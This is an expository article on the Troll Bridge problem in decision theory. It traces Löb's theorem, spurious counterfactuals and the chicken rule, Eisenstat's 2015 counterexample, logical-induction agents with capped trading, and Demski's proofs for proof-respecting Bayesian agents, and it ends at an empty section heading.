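# The Probabilistic Troll Bridge Problem

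## Löb's theorem, proof-based agents and the counterexample of 2015

Troll Bridge is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among actions. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a bad reason, for instance because the agent's logic is inconsistent, but not otherwise. Crossing safely is worth +10, staying put is worth 0, and an explosion is worth −10. The agent's logic is in fact consistent, so it could cross safely, but it stays put.

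The strange part is the agent's certainty that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Its proof of this is valid, but works only because the agent would act on it. Caution alone would not be strange, because an agent cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, and one that acts only on what it can prove might well avoid a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. Abram Demski, who wrote up the problem in *Troll Bridge* (2019), argues that the agent should be uncertain about what would happen. He also objects that it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He credits the results to Sam Eisenstat, who found the mathematical core in 2015, without the troll or the bridge.

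### Peano arithmetic and Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard formal theory of the natural numbers. It consists of a few axioms about zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus a principle of induction. Formulas and proofs are finite strings of symbols, so one can code them as numbers. "There is a proof of X in PA", usually written □X, then becomes a statement about numbers that PA itself can express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* points out that provability in a fixed theory has a single, unproblematic meaning, unlike necessity or knowledge. Programs are also finite strings, so PA can prove things about what a program returns, even when the program itself searches for proofs in PA.

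PA proves a good deal about its own provability. Whenever it proves X, it also proves □X. It proves that if X and "X implies Y" are both provable, so is Y. What it does not prove, in general, is □X → X: "if X is provable, then X is true". This looks harmless, since anyone who relies on PA takes it for granted. But Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves it only for those X that it proves anyway:

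> If PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X.

PA can prove this theorem about itself, in the form □(□X → X) → □X.

Let X be a contradiction such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. Then □⊥ → ⊥ means that PA does not prove a contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this, it also proves ⊥. So PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

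Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's, because Gödel's theorem still holds after we add an axiom to PA. Suppose PA proves □X → X. Then PA + ¬X proves that X is not provable in PA. This is equivalent to saying that PA + ¬X is consistent, so PA + ¬X proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, PA + ¬X is therefore inconsistent, which means PA proves X. Eisenstat's counterexample uses this second argument.

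The theorem matters for decisions because an agent that acts on proofs can make a statement true by proving it. If X describes the agent's action and its result, it may be evident from the agent's code that a proof of X would make X true. Löb's theorem then yields X without further support. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation where much of this work took place, published a primer on the theorem by Patrick LaVictoire. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced the primer, gives much the same reason for interest in the theorem, namely that it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

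### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

A proof-based agent takes the action for which it can prove the highest payoff. Vladimir Slepnev gave a precise version in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT is updateless decision theory, the family of decision rules he wanted to formalise, and the oracle is an idealised device that tells the agent whether a given statement has a proof. The world is a program U that returns a payoff. The agent is a program A inside it, with access to the source code of both. For each action a, the agent looks for a number u such that PA proves

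A() = a → U() = u,

and then it takes the action with the highest u.

The problem comes from classical logic, where "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, whatever Q is. An agent takes only one action, so for each action it does not take, "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is 0" is true, and so is "if the agent takes this action, the payoff is a million". If PA can prove that the agent will not take the action, it can prove every such conditional. A spurious counterfactual is a provable conditional about an action that intuitively misstates what the action would bring about. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein as the first to point out that such proofs are a problem for these agents.

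The standard illustration is a choice between a 5-dollar bill and a 10-dollar bill. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses a universe that pays out whichever amount the agent picks. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of a statement of the form "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One would expect it to take the 10. Now let X be the statement "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0".

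1. Suppose X is provable. A long enough search finds a proof with x = 5 and y = 0, and the agent takes the 5.
2. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of X is true.
3. The agent does not take the 10, so the second half of X is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. All of this follows from the source code, and PA can prove it: □X → X.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves X.
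6. The agent finds the proof and takes the 5.

PA has proved nothing false here. Because the agent takes the 5, "if it takes the 10, it gets 0" is true in classical logic. The mistake is to read this material conditional as a prediction of what would happen if the agent took the 10. A longer proof search doesn't help, because it only makes it more certain that the agent finds the proof.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent cheats slightly by taking the 5 if it finds a proof and the 10 by default. A more even-handed agent would take whichever action its proofs support, and the result would then depend on the search order. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) makes the same dependence explicit. The derivation requires the agent to know, for instance, that it would find a proof of "the 10 pays 0" before any proof that the 10 pays something else. Without some such condition,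 the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the 10, and PA would be inconsistent.

An agent that searches for short proofs first gets the right answer in the simple case, because the true payoffs follow in a line or two from the universe's code. But spurious proofs can be short too. Demski and Garrabrant note that replacing the universe with an equivalent program that is harder to predict lengthens the proofs of the true payoffs but hardly lengthens the spurious ones.

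Vladimir Nesov found a more robust repair, called the chicken rule. If the agent proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. Slepnev's agent runs this check before anything else. In the choice between bills, PA proves from the universe's code alone that taking the 10 pays 10. If PA also proved that taking the 10 pays 0, it would prove that the agent does not take the 10. The chicken rule would then make the agent take it, so PA would have proved a falsehood. Therefore, as long as PA proves only truths, the spurious statement has no proof, and the agent takes the 10.

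Benson-Tilsen shows that for a simple class of agents that know their own search order, some version of this trick is the only search strategy that guarantees the best available payoff. He also raises the concern that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether the agent would keep the clause if it could rewrite its own code. A more important limit is that the argument needs PA to prove the *correct* payoff of each action, so that a wrong one would contradict it. Where PA cannot prove the correct payoff, the chicken rule offers no such protection.

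### The same trouble with probabilities

One might blame all this on the crudeness of an agent that deals only in proofs. Most decision theory works with probabilities, and evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the action with the highest conditional expectation, the expected payoff given that one takes the action:

E[U | A = a] = Σᵤ u · P(U = u and A = a) / P(A = a),

where the sum runs over the possible payoffs u. Causal decision theory (CDT), in the wide sense in which Demski uses the name, is any rule that chooses by counterfactual expectations: the payoffs the agent expects if it were to take each action, whether or not it computes them from conditional probabilities and whether or not they rest on physical causation.

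The EDT formula is undefined when P(A = a) is zero, because the numerator is then also zero and the result is 0/0. This happens easily to an agent that respects proofs, meaning that it gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and 0 to whatever it has refuted. Once such an agent proves from its own code that it will take the 5, its expectation for taking the 10 is undefined, whereas the proof-based agent could prove anything about the action it would not take.

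The chicken rule carries over, so the agent immediately takes any action that has probability zero. Benson-Tilsen warns that, in one way of assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal. Even a well-defined conditional expectation may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged their circuits, in which case they would be insane and much else would go wrong. Their conditional expectation for going right is therefore well defined but terrible. If they always go left because of that expectation, something is wrong with their reasoning.

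### Eisenstat's counterexample

The chicken rule keeps an agent from proving what it will not do, but it does not determine which of the agent's provable conditionals should be accepted as counterfactuals. Readers of Slepnev's 2011 post were already asking whether proof length could settle this, and one commenter warned that someone could defeat such a test by altering the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. At a MIRI workshop on decision theory in May 2015, Scott Garrabrant conjectured that if the shortest proof of "φ implies ψ" is much shorter than the shortest proof of "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is a legitimate counterfactual consequence of φ.

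He deliberately kept the conjecture informal. He gave examples of "legitimate counterfactual consequence" on which people's intuitions agreed, but no definition, and he did not specify a proof system or say what "much shorter" meant. The conjecture offered only a sufficient condition. Most people at the workshop thought it had to be false but could not find a counterexample, and they began calling it the Trolljecture.

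Eisenstat found one soon afterwards. The cleaned-up version, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* (2015), needs only two short programs, which can refer to each other's code:

```
U():  if A() = 1 and PA is consistent, return 10
      if A() = 1 and PA is inconsistent, return 0
      if A() = 2, return 5

A():  if PA proves "A() = 1 → U() = 10", return 1
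      otherwise, return 2
```

If action 1 is crossing and action 2 is staying, this is Troll Bridge with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. The agent is a simplified proof-based one. Action 2 clearly yields 5, so the agent only needs to check whether action 1 provably yields 10.

Eisenstat shows that PA proves action 1 pays 0, although PA's consistency would suggest that it pays 10. The proof, carried out inside PA, starts by assuming the opposite, that A() = 1 and U() is not 0.

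1. PA is consistent, since otherwise action 1 would have returned 0.
2. The agent took action 1, so by its code the proof search succeeded: PA proves A() = 1 → U() = 10.
3. PA can verify that the search succeeds and that success leads to action 1. So PA also proves A() = 1.
4. If PA proved A() = 1 → U() = 0 as well, it would prove both U() = 10 and U() = 0, which step 1 rules out. So PA does not prove A() = 1 → U() = 0.
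5. When a theory does not prove a statement, one can add the statement's negation without contradiction. The negation here is "A() = 1 and U() is not 0", which is the assumption itself.

So PA together with the assumption proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that combined theory is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the assumption and so proves A() = 1 → U() = 0.

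The result also follows from a shorter argument. The agent takes action 1 only if it has proved that it will get 10. It can get 10 only if PA is consistent, so the agent would in effect have proved that PA is consistent, which is possible only if PA is inconsistent. In that case the payoff is 0.

The agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5. If it had found a proof that action 1 yields 10, it would have taken action 1 and received both 10 and 0, given that PA proves only truths.

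The conjecture applies only if the rival statement, that action 1 does *not* pay 0, lacks a comparably short proof. The rival statement has no proof at all, because it is false in some mathematical structures that satisfy all of PA's axioms. PA cannot prove its own consistency, so "PA is inconsistent" holds in some such structures. In these, every statement counts as provable, so the agent's search succeeds, it takes action 1, and it gets 0. By the conjecture, 0 is therefore the legitimate counterfactual payoff of action 1. By the same reasoning, PA would be inconsistent if the agent took action 1.

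Those structures also show why the chicken rule doesn't help. The agent takes action 1 in some of them, so PA never proves that it won't, and the rule never applies. Eisenstat's earlier version of the example used an agent with the chicken rule and had the same result. The example also works when the rival proof exists. If the agent searches only for proofs of length up to n, PA can prove that action 1 yields 10, because a computation of the agent shows that it takes action 2, which makes the "if" clause false. That proof must be longer than n, since the agent would otherwise have found it and taken action 1. The length of the proof that action 1 yields 0 grows only with the logarithm of n.

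Eisenstat partly accepts the objection that intuition is a poor guide to what an agent would get by doing something it provably has no reason to do. He grants that the right attitude to action 1 may be to spread probability over 0 and 10, but he finds it surprising that a notion of counterfactual should be *certain* of 0. He also considers making counterfactuals relative to what the reasoner knows. People know that PA is consistent and PA does not prove it, so perhaps the right answer differs between them. But a lack of information should leave the payoff open, and PA gives a definite answer that looks wrong.

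Eisenstat traces the problem to step 2, which goes from "the agent took action 1" to "its proof search must have succeeded". The search causes the action, so the proof reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. This is logically valid, but it is the wrong kind of inference for working out what would happen if the agent took action 1. Eisenstat compares it with Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. To find the result of an intervention in such a network, you cut the arrows leading into the chosen variable, so that the change spreads only to its effects. Cutting the arrow from search to action would leave PA consistent and the payoff at 10. But nobody had a good counterpart of that operation for logical statements, where it is unclear what the arrows would be, and *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* does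 not supply one.

In *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, LaVictoire tried to rescue the conjecture by comparing the lengths of proofs from deliberately inconsistent premises, including "PA is consistent" and "A() = 1". This gives the intuitive payoff of 10 in Eisenstat's example. Eisenstat then found another counterexample, in which the payoff depends on an arithmetical statement too hard to settle with a short proof, and LaVictoire added a note that the revised version fails too.

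## 2017 to 2018: the bridge and agents that reason by logical induction

Eisenstat's agent of 2015 takes an action only if it can prove what utility the action yields. An agent with degrees of belief might do better, because it could judge that crossing is probably safe, cross, and see the bridge hold. Checking this requires a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, which ordinary probability theory does not supply. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) explain why in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, and by the laws of probability a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if φ is true, a perfectly consistent reasoner has to be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without calculating any digits of π. Logical induction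 is their proposal for a reasoner that can be unsure of φ and still be reasonable.

### Prices as probabilities

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical statements as prices in a market. A share in φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%. On each day n, the algorithm issues a new list of prices, Pₙ. A theorem prover also publishes a growing list of proved statements, which on day n might contain everything that PA proves in at most n characters.

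A trader is a program that takes the current and past prices as input and outputs orders to buy and sell shares. Its orders have to vary continuously with the prices. Otherwise a sentence like "my price today is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, because a trader could buy whenever the price was below 50 cents and sell whenever it was not. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must neither buy nor sell at some price in between.

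Suppose the market prices 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Once the theorem prover publishes 1 + 1 = 2, every share is certain to be worth a dollar. From then on the trader gains 50 cents a day, having risked only what it spent before the proof appeared. *Logical Induction* (2016), the long paper that sets out the theory, defines exploitation by valuing the trader's holdings each day under every assignment of true and false that is still compatible with the published theorems. The trader exploits the market if, over time, these valuations have a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor if no trader that runs in polynomial time exploits it.

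Such markets exist, and *Logical Induction* constructs one in three parts:

- A budgeting routine scales down any order that could lose more than the trader has left.
- A second routine adds all the budgeted traders together into one "supertrader". Each has a fixed initial weight, and the weights shrink along the list so that the sum stays finite.
- A third routine searches for prices at which the supertrader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whatever turns out to be true.

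The supertrader gains less than a dollar in total over all days. Since the budgets also limit what its members can lose, no member can win without limit.

The requirement that nobody can exploit the market has several consequences. Prices converge, and in the limit they obey the laws of probability, with every theorem priced at 1. The inductor also learns patterns ahead of the proofs. If a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if its proof takes far longer to appear. A statement that PA can neither prove nor refute keeps a limiting price strictly between 0 and 1. The consistency of PA is such a statement, so its limiting price stays below 1, although the inductor does learn to expect no contradiction among proofs up to any computable length. These guarantees concern the long run and don't ensure that the price of a particular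 statement is accurate on a particular day, which matters for the bridge.

### Deciding and exploring

An agent can use these prices to make decisions in a sequence of problems, one for each n. In problem n, it uses Pₙ to find the expected utility conditional on each action, and takes the action with the highest. This is EDT with market prices as the probabilities. Conditioning a logical inductor's prices on a statement gives a logical inductor for PA plus that statement, so conditioning works much like adding an axiom. An inductor that has come to believe "if I cross, I get nothing" will therefore put a low value on crossing.

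Conditional expectations require every action to have a positive probability, so the agent explores, meaning that it occasionally takes an action regardless of its expected payoff. It can use its own prices to make exploration unpredictable. Let Sₙ be the sentence "the price of Sₙ on day n is below ε", for some small ε, and let the agent explore whenever Sₙ is true. If the price were clearly below ε, traders would buy shares of Sₙ, which would be certain to pay out, and if it were clearly above ε, they would sell. *Logical Induction* proves that the price converges to ε, so the inductor can do no better than to assign exploration a probability of ε.

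Exploration handles the choice between 5 and 10 dollars. An agent that wrongly believes taking the 10 pays badly will sometimes take it anyway and learn what it actually pays.

Exploration is also closely related to the chicken rule, as Demski points out in *Troll Bridge*. The rule can be loosened so that the agent takes any action with a probability below ε, not only those it has proved it will not take. A small further change makes the agent take each action at random with probability ε. The chicken rule prevents the agent from proving that it will not take an action, while exploration gives it experience of every action. This is why the troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of random exploration rather than because crossing is a good idea.

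### The proof sketch of December 2017

Demski first described this troll in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The payoffs are 5 for staying, 0 for an explosion and 10 for a safe crossing:

```
U(n):  if A(n) = 0, return 5
       if A(n) = 1 and the agent is exploring, return 0
       if A(n) = 1 and the agent is not exploring, return 10
```

The agent in that post first runs its inductor to an early stage f(n), where f(n) might be log n, and uses the prices from that stage to choose a policy. A policy is a program that takes the later prices Pₙ as input and returns an action. On exploration steps, the agent picks a policy at random.

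Choosing a policy early lets the agent commit before it learns too much. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks you for money. On tails, it gives you a larger sum if you would have paid on heads. The coin can be replaced by a mathematical fact that is hard to compute. An agent that chooses its policy before computing the fact will agree to pay, because paying is worth it on average. Demski argues that early policy selection handles several such puzzles, but he calls it a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance on how to choose f.

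He was fairly sure that it does not handle the bridge. An agent that starts with a low opinion of crossing will cross only when it explores, and the bridge will blow up each time, so the agent will never revise its opinion. That failure depends on the agent's initial beliefs, but the argument below, whose ideas Demski credits mainly to Eisenstat, is meant to show that an agent with favourable initial beliefs fails in the same way. Let C be the statement "if A(n) = 1, then U(n) = 0".

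1. Suppose the theorem prover has published a proof of C by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
3. By its code, the agent crosses either because it is exploring or because the policy it rated best returns "cross".
4. By stage f(n) the inductor has a proof that crossing pays 0, while staying pays 5. If n is large enough for the prices to reflect this, the policy it rates best returns "stay".
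5. So the agent is exploring, the troll blows up the bridge, and U(n) = 0.
6. Dropping the second assumption: if the agent crosses, then U(n) = 0. This is C.
7. Dropping the first assumption: if there is a proof of C by stage f(n), then C is true, for every sufficiently large n.
8. The agent can go through all this reasoning itself. By Löb's theorem it concludes that C is true for every sufficiently large n.
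9. It can tell whether n is large enough by checking how close to consistent its prices for statements of this kind are.
10. The agent therefore stays, except when it explores.

If the argument works, the agent will cross only when exploring, and every one of those crossings will end in an explosion. C will then be true, and no amount of later experience will count against it.

A slower f helps in counterfactual mugging because it lets the agent commit before it has computed even the easier coins, though the agent then chooses its policy with cruder beliefs. In Troll Bridge, a slower f only delays the point at which the agent sees the general argument. Suppose the argument first appears at stage 100 of the market. With f(n) = log n, the agent will not see it until n is around e¹⁰⁰, but after that it will see it in every problem. To keep the agent from ever seeing it, f would have to stop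 growing, and the agent would then choose all its policies with the beliefs of an immature market.

### Christiano's doubt

Demski had not checked the sketch in detail. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, commented under the post that he did not believe the argument, and that one had to be very careful about "sufficiently large" and Löb's theorem. As a test case, he asked what would happen if a trader with 90% of the market's initial wealth tried to get the agent to cross.

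The question is about step 4. A published proof of C might not lower the price of crossing right away, because a rich trader could keep the price up for some time by betting against the theorem. If the agent would cross despite a proof of C, it would be crossing deliberately, so the bridge would hold, C would be false, and step 7 would fail.

Demski replied that it depends on the inductor. In one version, the price of a statement jumps to $1 as soon as the theorem prover publishes it. The rich trader is then "knocked out immediately", and step 4 is safe. The usual inductor comes to believe proved statements quickly, but not immediately. Demski said he would be surprised if this difference changed the outcome much, but he could see how it might block the proof, and he agreed that someone should check.

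### Capping the trades

In February 2018 another participant in the discussion worked through Christiano's question and concluded that, in the version where prices jump, the agent probably ends up refusing to cross. The standard inductor appeared to allow the same failure, for a less obvious reason related to how it budgets its traders.

In the construction in *Logical Induction*, the budgeting routine multiplies each order by

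1 / max(1, possible loss / money left),

using the least favourable case that is still compatible with the published theorems. The factor shrinks an order only if the order might lose money. Once the theorem prover has published φ, every remaining case agrees that a share in φ is worth a dollar, so buying it at 99 cents cannot lose. A trader with $10 left can order a million shares, and the routine lets the whole order through.

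The number of shares a trader can order grows doubly exponentially with the day, so even a trader with a tiny initial weight can soon outweigh all the others. Since the market has to choose prices at which the supertrader gains almost nothing, the price of φ has to rise almost to $1. Christiano's rich trader cannot keep the price down, because it has to stake real money against a theorem. So in the standard inductor, a proof of C does seem to cause belief in C, as step 4 requires.

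The same loophole affects the choice between $5 and $10. A rich trader might bet heavily that anyone who takes the $10 gets mauled by wolves. If a proof then appears that taking the $10 simply pays $10, some small trader can bet an enormous amount on it, and the agent takes the $10. Proving an outcome therefore helps to bring it about, which is the kind of link Löb's theorem relies on. The participant strongly suspected that one could make any logical inductor settle on either bill by arranging the order in which proofs appear.

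The proposed repair changes one term in the budgeting factor:

1 / max(1, number of shares traded / money left).

A trader with $10 left can now trade at most 10 shares a day, even when it bets on a theorem and cannot lose. Buying 10 shares at 99 cents gains it 10 cents, whereas the old rule would have let it gain $10,000. A published proof no longer guarantees that any trader can push the price to $1, so the step from "proved" to "believed" can fail.

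This leaves room for a trader, called the enforcer, designed to keep the agent crossing. The payoffs in this version are 1 for a safe crossing, 0.5 for staying and 0 for an explosion. *Logical Induction* computes the expectation of a payoff U between 0 and 1 as the average of the prices of "U > 0", "U > 1/n", "U > 2/n" and so on. The enforcer tracks each of these prices conditional on crossing. It starts to buy when one falls below 0.51, and by 0.505 it is ready to spend its entire initial budget. Unless the other traders can sell it more than it can buy, all these prices stay above 0.505, and so does the expected payoff conditional on crossing. From some day on, the inductor's estimate of the payoff for staying is within 0.005 of the true value, 0.5. If the enforcer begins trading after that day, the estimate for crossing is always higher, so the agent crosses on every step except those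 where exploration makes it stay.

The enforcer has to stay richer than its opponents. At the market's prices, its purchases roughly match what everyone else sells, so the others can overwhelm it only if their combined cap is higher than its own. A lemma shows that their combined cap is at most 7 shares, minus the enforcer's net winnings so far or plus its net losses. The enforcer pays at most 51 cents for a share that is worth a dollar whenever the agent crosses deliberately. If the agent explores 2% of the time, and half of those steps lead onto the bridge, the enforcer makes about 47 cents per share on average. Because it starts with a much larger bankroll and the odds favour it, the enforcer is very unlikely ever to fall behind.

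The enforcer changes step 4. If a proof of C appeared, the enforcer would keep buying, the agent would cross deliberately, and the bridge would hold. A proof of C therefore no longer makes C true, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the proof never appears.

Several parts of this were assumptions or gaps:

- The theorem prover must not reveal explosions sooner than safe crossings, because the enforcer could then run out of money while its winnings were still unconfirmed. It is enough for the agent to observe each payoff right after acting.
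- The calculation treats exploration as truly random, although it is only pseudo-random.
- It assumes that a payoff is completely uncertain until it is revealed, and it ignores small errors in the market's search for prices.
- The claim about bankrolls resembles known results on gambler's ruin, but the participant had no proof of the version needed here.

Even under all these assumptions, the agent keeps crossing only with high probability, though a larger initial budget for the enforcer can make that probability as high as desired. Someone also has to build the enforcer by hand, knowing in advance that crossing is the right answer. The solution's inventor called it a hack and expected a real solution to work without exploration.

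The modified market is no longer a logical inductor, because some polynomial-time traders can exploit it by placing rapidly growing bets on settled statements whose prices approach $1 too slowly. The participant argued that every good property proved in *Logical Induction* still holds, because the traders in those proofs either never need to trade many more shares than they could pay for or can be rewritten so that they don't.

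### Later claims and the objection to looseness

In 2019 Demski returned to exploration in *Troll Bridge*, with payoffs of 10, 0 and −10 and a troll that blows up the bridge if the agent is exploring or if PA is inconsistent. He first took an agent that respects proofs outright, which removes the gap at step 4. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing pays −10 on a given round, and that it crosses anyway. It can also prove that staying pays 0, so unless PA is inconsistent, it expects exactly −10 from crossing and 0 from staying. It therefore crossed either because it was exploring or because its logic is inconsistent and the chicken rule made it cross. The bridge blows up in both cases, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing pays −10. Demski granted that an agent that only updates on proofs is not a good model of uncertainty about mathematics.

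Demski also claimed that an agent using logical induction might cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 on each round and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, then one day find the proof and stop crossing. He wrote that this case is a little more complicated and left out the proof of this claim. No full version seems to have appeared since. The 2017 sketch and the 2018 budgeting loophole make the claim plausible, but the sketch leaves "sufficiently large" vague, and the loophole shows only how a proof could come to dominate the prices. It is therefore still unproved that the standard inductor must fail.

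Demski's objection to the repair does not depend on that. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, from 2021, he accepts that an agent whose respect for logic is somewhat loose may cross, and he thinks the approach is worth pursuing. But he calls the looseness an "unprincipled exception". A market that underprices a theorem offers a guaranteed profit, and by every general principle about good beliefs, a trader should take it. With capped trades, this is the profit that a trader with $10 cannot make on a theorem priced at 99 cents. Raising the cap improves the agent's beliefs but worsens its decision at the bridge, and no principle about beliefs explains why one should stop raising it. He therefore asks for an agent that gives probability 1 to whatever it has proved and still crosses.

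## 2019 to 2020: Demski's proof for a Bayesian agent and the objections to it

In *Troll Bridge*, Demski proves that an agent that respects proofs completely stays off the bridge. Christiano's doubt about how fast a market absorbs a theorem does not arise for such an agent. Demski credits Eisenstat with most of the interpretation as well as the results, and thinks, without being sure, that Tsvi Benson-Tilsen came up with the troll story.

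The post was online by 26 August 2019, and at first it gave the argument only for an agent that acts on proofs. That day, Andrew Jacob Sauer commented that an agent confident but not certain of its own consistency would cross, because its expected payoff would be above zero. Demski agreed that such an agent seems like it should cross, promised to show why this is harder than it looks, and later added a version with probabilities to the post.

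### The purely logical proof

Demski's first agent is a fuller version of the one from 2015. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved, and stays put if it proves nothing. Crossing pays −10 if PA is inconsistent and 10 otherwise, and staying pays 0. Let C be the statement "if the agent crosses, then U = −10". The argument runs inside PA:

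1. Suppose the agent crosses.
2. Suppose also that PA proves C.
3. The agent can prove that staying pays 0, so it crosses only if it has proved something at least as good about crossing. PA has therefore proved that crossing pays 10, or that it pays 0.
4. PA has now proved two different payoffs for crossing, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Dropping the second assumption: if PA proves C, then C is true.
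7. By Löb's theorem, C is true, so U = −10.
8. Dropping the first assumption: if the agent crosses, then U = −10. This is C.

Step 4 skips some reasoning, because two conditionals with different payoffs imply only that the agent doesn't cross, which isn't yet a contradiction. But once PA has proved that the agent doesn't cross, it can also prove "if the agent crosses, U = 10", because the "if" clause is false. PA can prove that this proof exists and, from the agent's code, that such a proof makes the agent cross. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, which is a contradiction.

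Step 7 has a more serious gap, which Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in the comments. Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □C → C outright, but the argument derives it only on the assumption that the agent crosses. If that were enough, one could always infer A → B from A → (□B → B). Armstrong takes A to be the statement □B → B itself. The premise is then trivially true, and the conclusion is (□B → B) → B for any B. If B is a contradiction, PA would then prove that its own consistency implies a contradiction, which it can't do unless it proves falsehoods.

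Armstrong asked whether anyone could fix the hole, and swapping the first two lines of the proof does so. The proof now assumes first that PA proves C, and then that the agent crosses. Steps 3 to 5 use both assumptions but don't depend on their order, so U = −10 follows as before. Discharging the assumption that the agent crosses gives C, and discharging the other gives □C → C with no assumptions left. PA can prove this, so Löb's theorem applies. The swap works because the assumption that caused the problem, that the agent crosses, becomes the "if" clause of C.

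Armstrong also objected that the argument depends on the agent's default. If the agent crosses when it has proved nothing, step 3 fails. Demski replied that the troll could be changed to blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default, though he had not checked that variant in detail. He added that if an agent needs the right default to reason sensibly, someone has to know that default in advance. Armstrong then proposed an agent whose default would never be used, but he withdrew the example after Demski showed how the proof still works.

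### The probabilistic proof

The agent in the later version has a probability distribution P that respects proofs. Demski first assumes that the agent is logically omniscient, meaning that P gives probability 0 to everything PA can refute, however long the refutation is.

```
A():  if P(cross) = 0, cross
      if P(stay) = 0, stay
      otherwise, take the action with the higher conditional expectation
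      (if they are equal, stay)

U():  if A() = cross because P(cross) = 0, return -10
      if A() = cross for any other reason, return 10
      if A() = stay, return 0
```

The agent's first two lines are a chicken rule, which ensures that both conditional expectations exist whenever the agent compares them. The troll reacts only to the first line. That line would apply if PA were inconsistent, because PA would then refute everything, including the statement that the agent crosses. The agent can't rule this out, since PA doesn't prove its own consistency.

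The proof makes its assumptions in the safe order:

1. Suppose PA proves C.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. Either P(cross) = 0, or crossing had the higher conditional expectation. In every other case the code makes it stay.
3. Suppose crossing had the higher conditional expectation. Then P(cross) is positive. Since PA proves C, it refutes "the agent crosses and U is not −10", so P gives that combination probability 0. All the probability of crossing therefore falls on cases in which U = −10. By the troll's code, those are exactly the cases in which the first line caused the crossing. So the conditional expectation of crossing is −10.
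4. PA can also prove from the code that staying pays 0, so the conditional expectation of staying is 0. That is higher than −10, and the agent would have stayed. This rules out the supposition in step 3.
5. The agent therefore crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Dropping the assumption that the agent crosses gives C. Dropping the assumption that PA proves C gives □C → C.
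7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves C.

The agent is now certain of C. Suppose PA proves only truths and P gives positive probability to everything PA doesn't refute. Then neither of the first two lines applies, because each would make the agent do the opposite of what PA had proved. The agent then compares −10 with 0 and stays.

### What happens to the risk

Say the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its logic is faulty. If it weighed the risk of crossing in the ordinary way, it would get

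0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8,

which is much better than 0. But the agent is certain of C, so it gives no probability to crossing with sound logic. In the 99% of cases where its logic is sound, it stays. It crosses only in the other 1%, where the bridge explodes. Its conditional expectation for crossing is therefore

(0.01 × −10) / 0.01 = −10.

The 1% cancels. A one-in-a-billion chance of faulty logic would give the same answer.

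The size of the explosion hardly matters either. Demski considers one with a payoff of −0.000001. Weighing the risk now gives crossing a value of almost 9.9, but the agent computes −0.000001, which is still less than 0, so it refuses to cross. This example also counters a commenter's claim that the result comes from excessive caution about the worst case. The agent refuses because it has stopped considering any other result of crossing, not because it gives the explosion too much weight.

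Demski objects to the purely logical agent's reasoning but not to its refusal to cross, since an agent that needs proofs cannot take a calculated risk. A probabilistic agent can take such a risk, so he regards its refusal as an outright mistake.

The result doesn't depend on the tie-breaking rule. If the agent crosses when the two expectations are equal, Demski has the troll blow up the bridge in that case too, and the proof works the same way. This change to the troll may not be needed, because once PA has proved C, the expectations are −10 and 0, so no tie can occur.

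Replacing the chicken rule with exploration, a close relative, doesn't help either, because the troll can punish exploration too and the proof keeps the same form. A looser chicken rule that covers every action with a probability below ε fails for the same reason. Demski justifies the looser rule by arguing that an agent has little experience of actions it almost never takes, so it should distrust its expectations about them nearly as much as undefined ones. Deleting the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent. Demski calls this a catch-22 and notes that spurious proofs are the much more common problem.

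### Agents that have not found the proof

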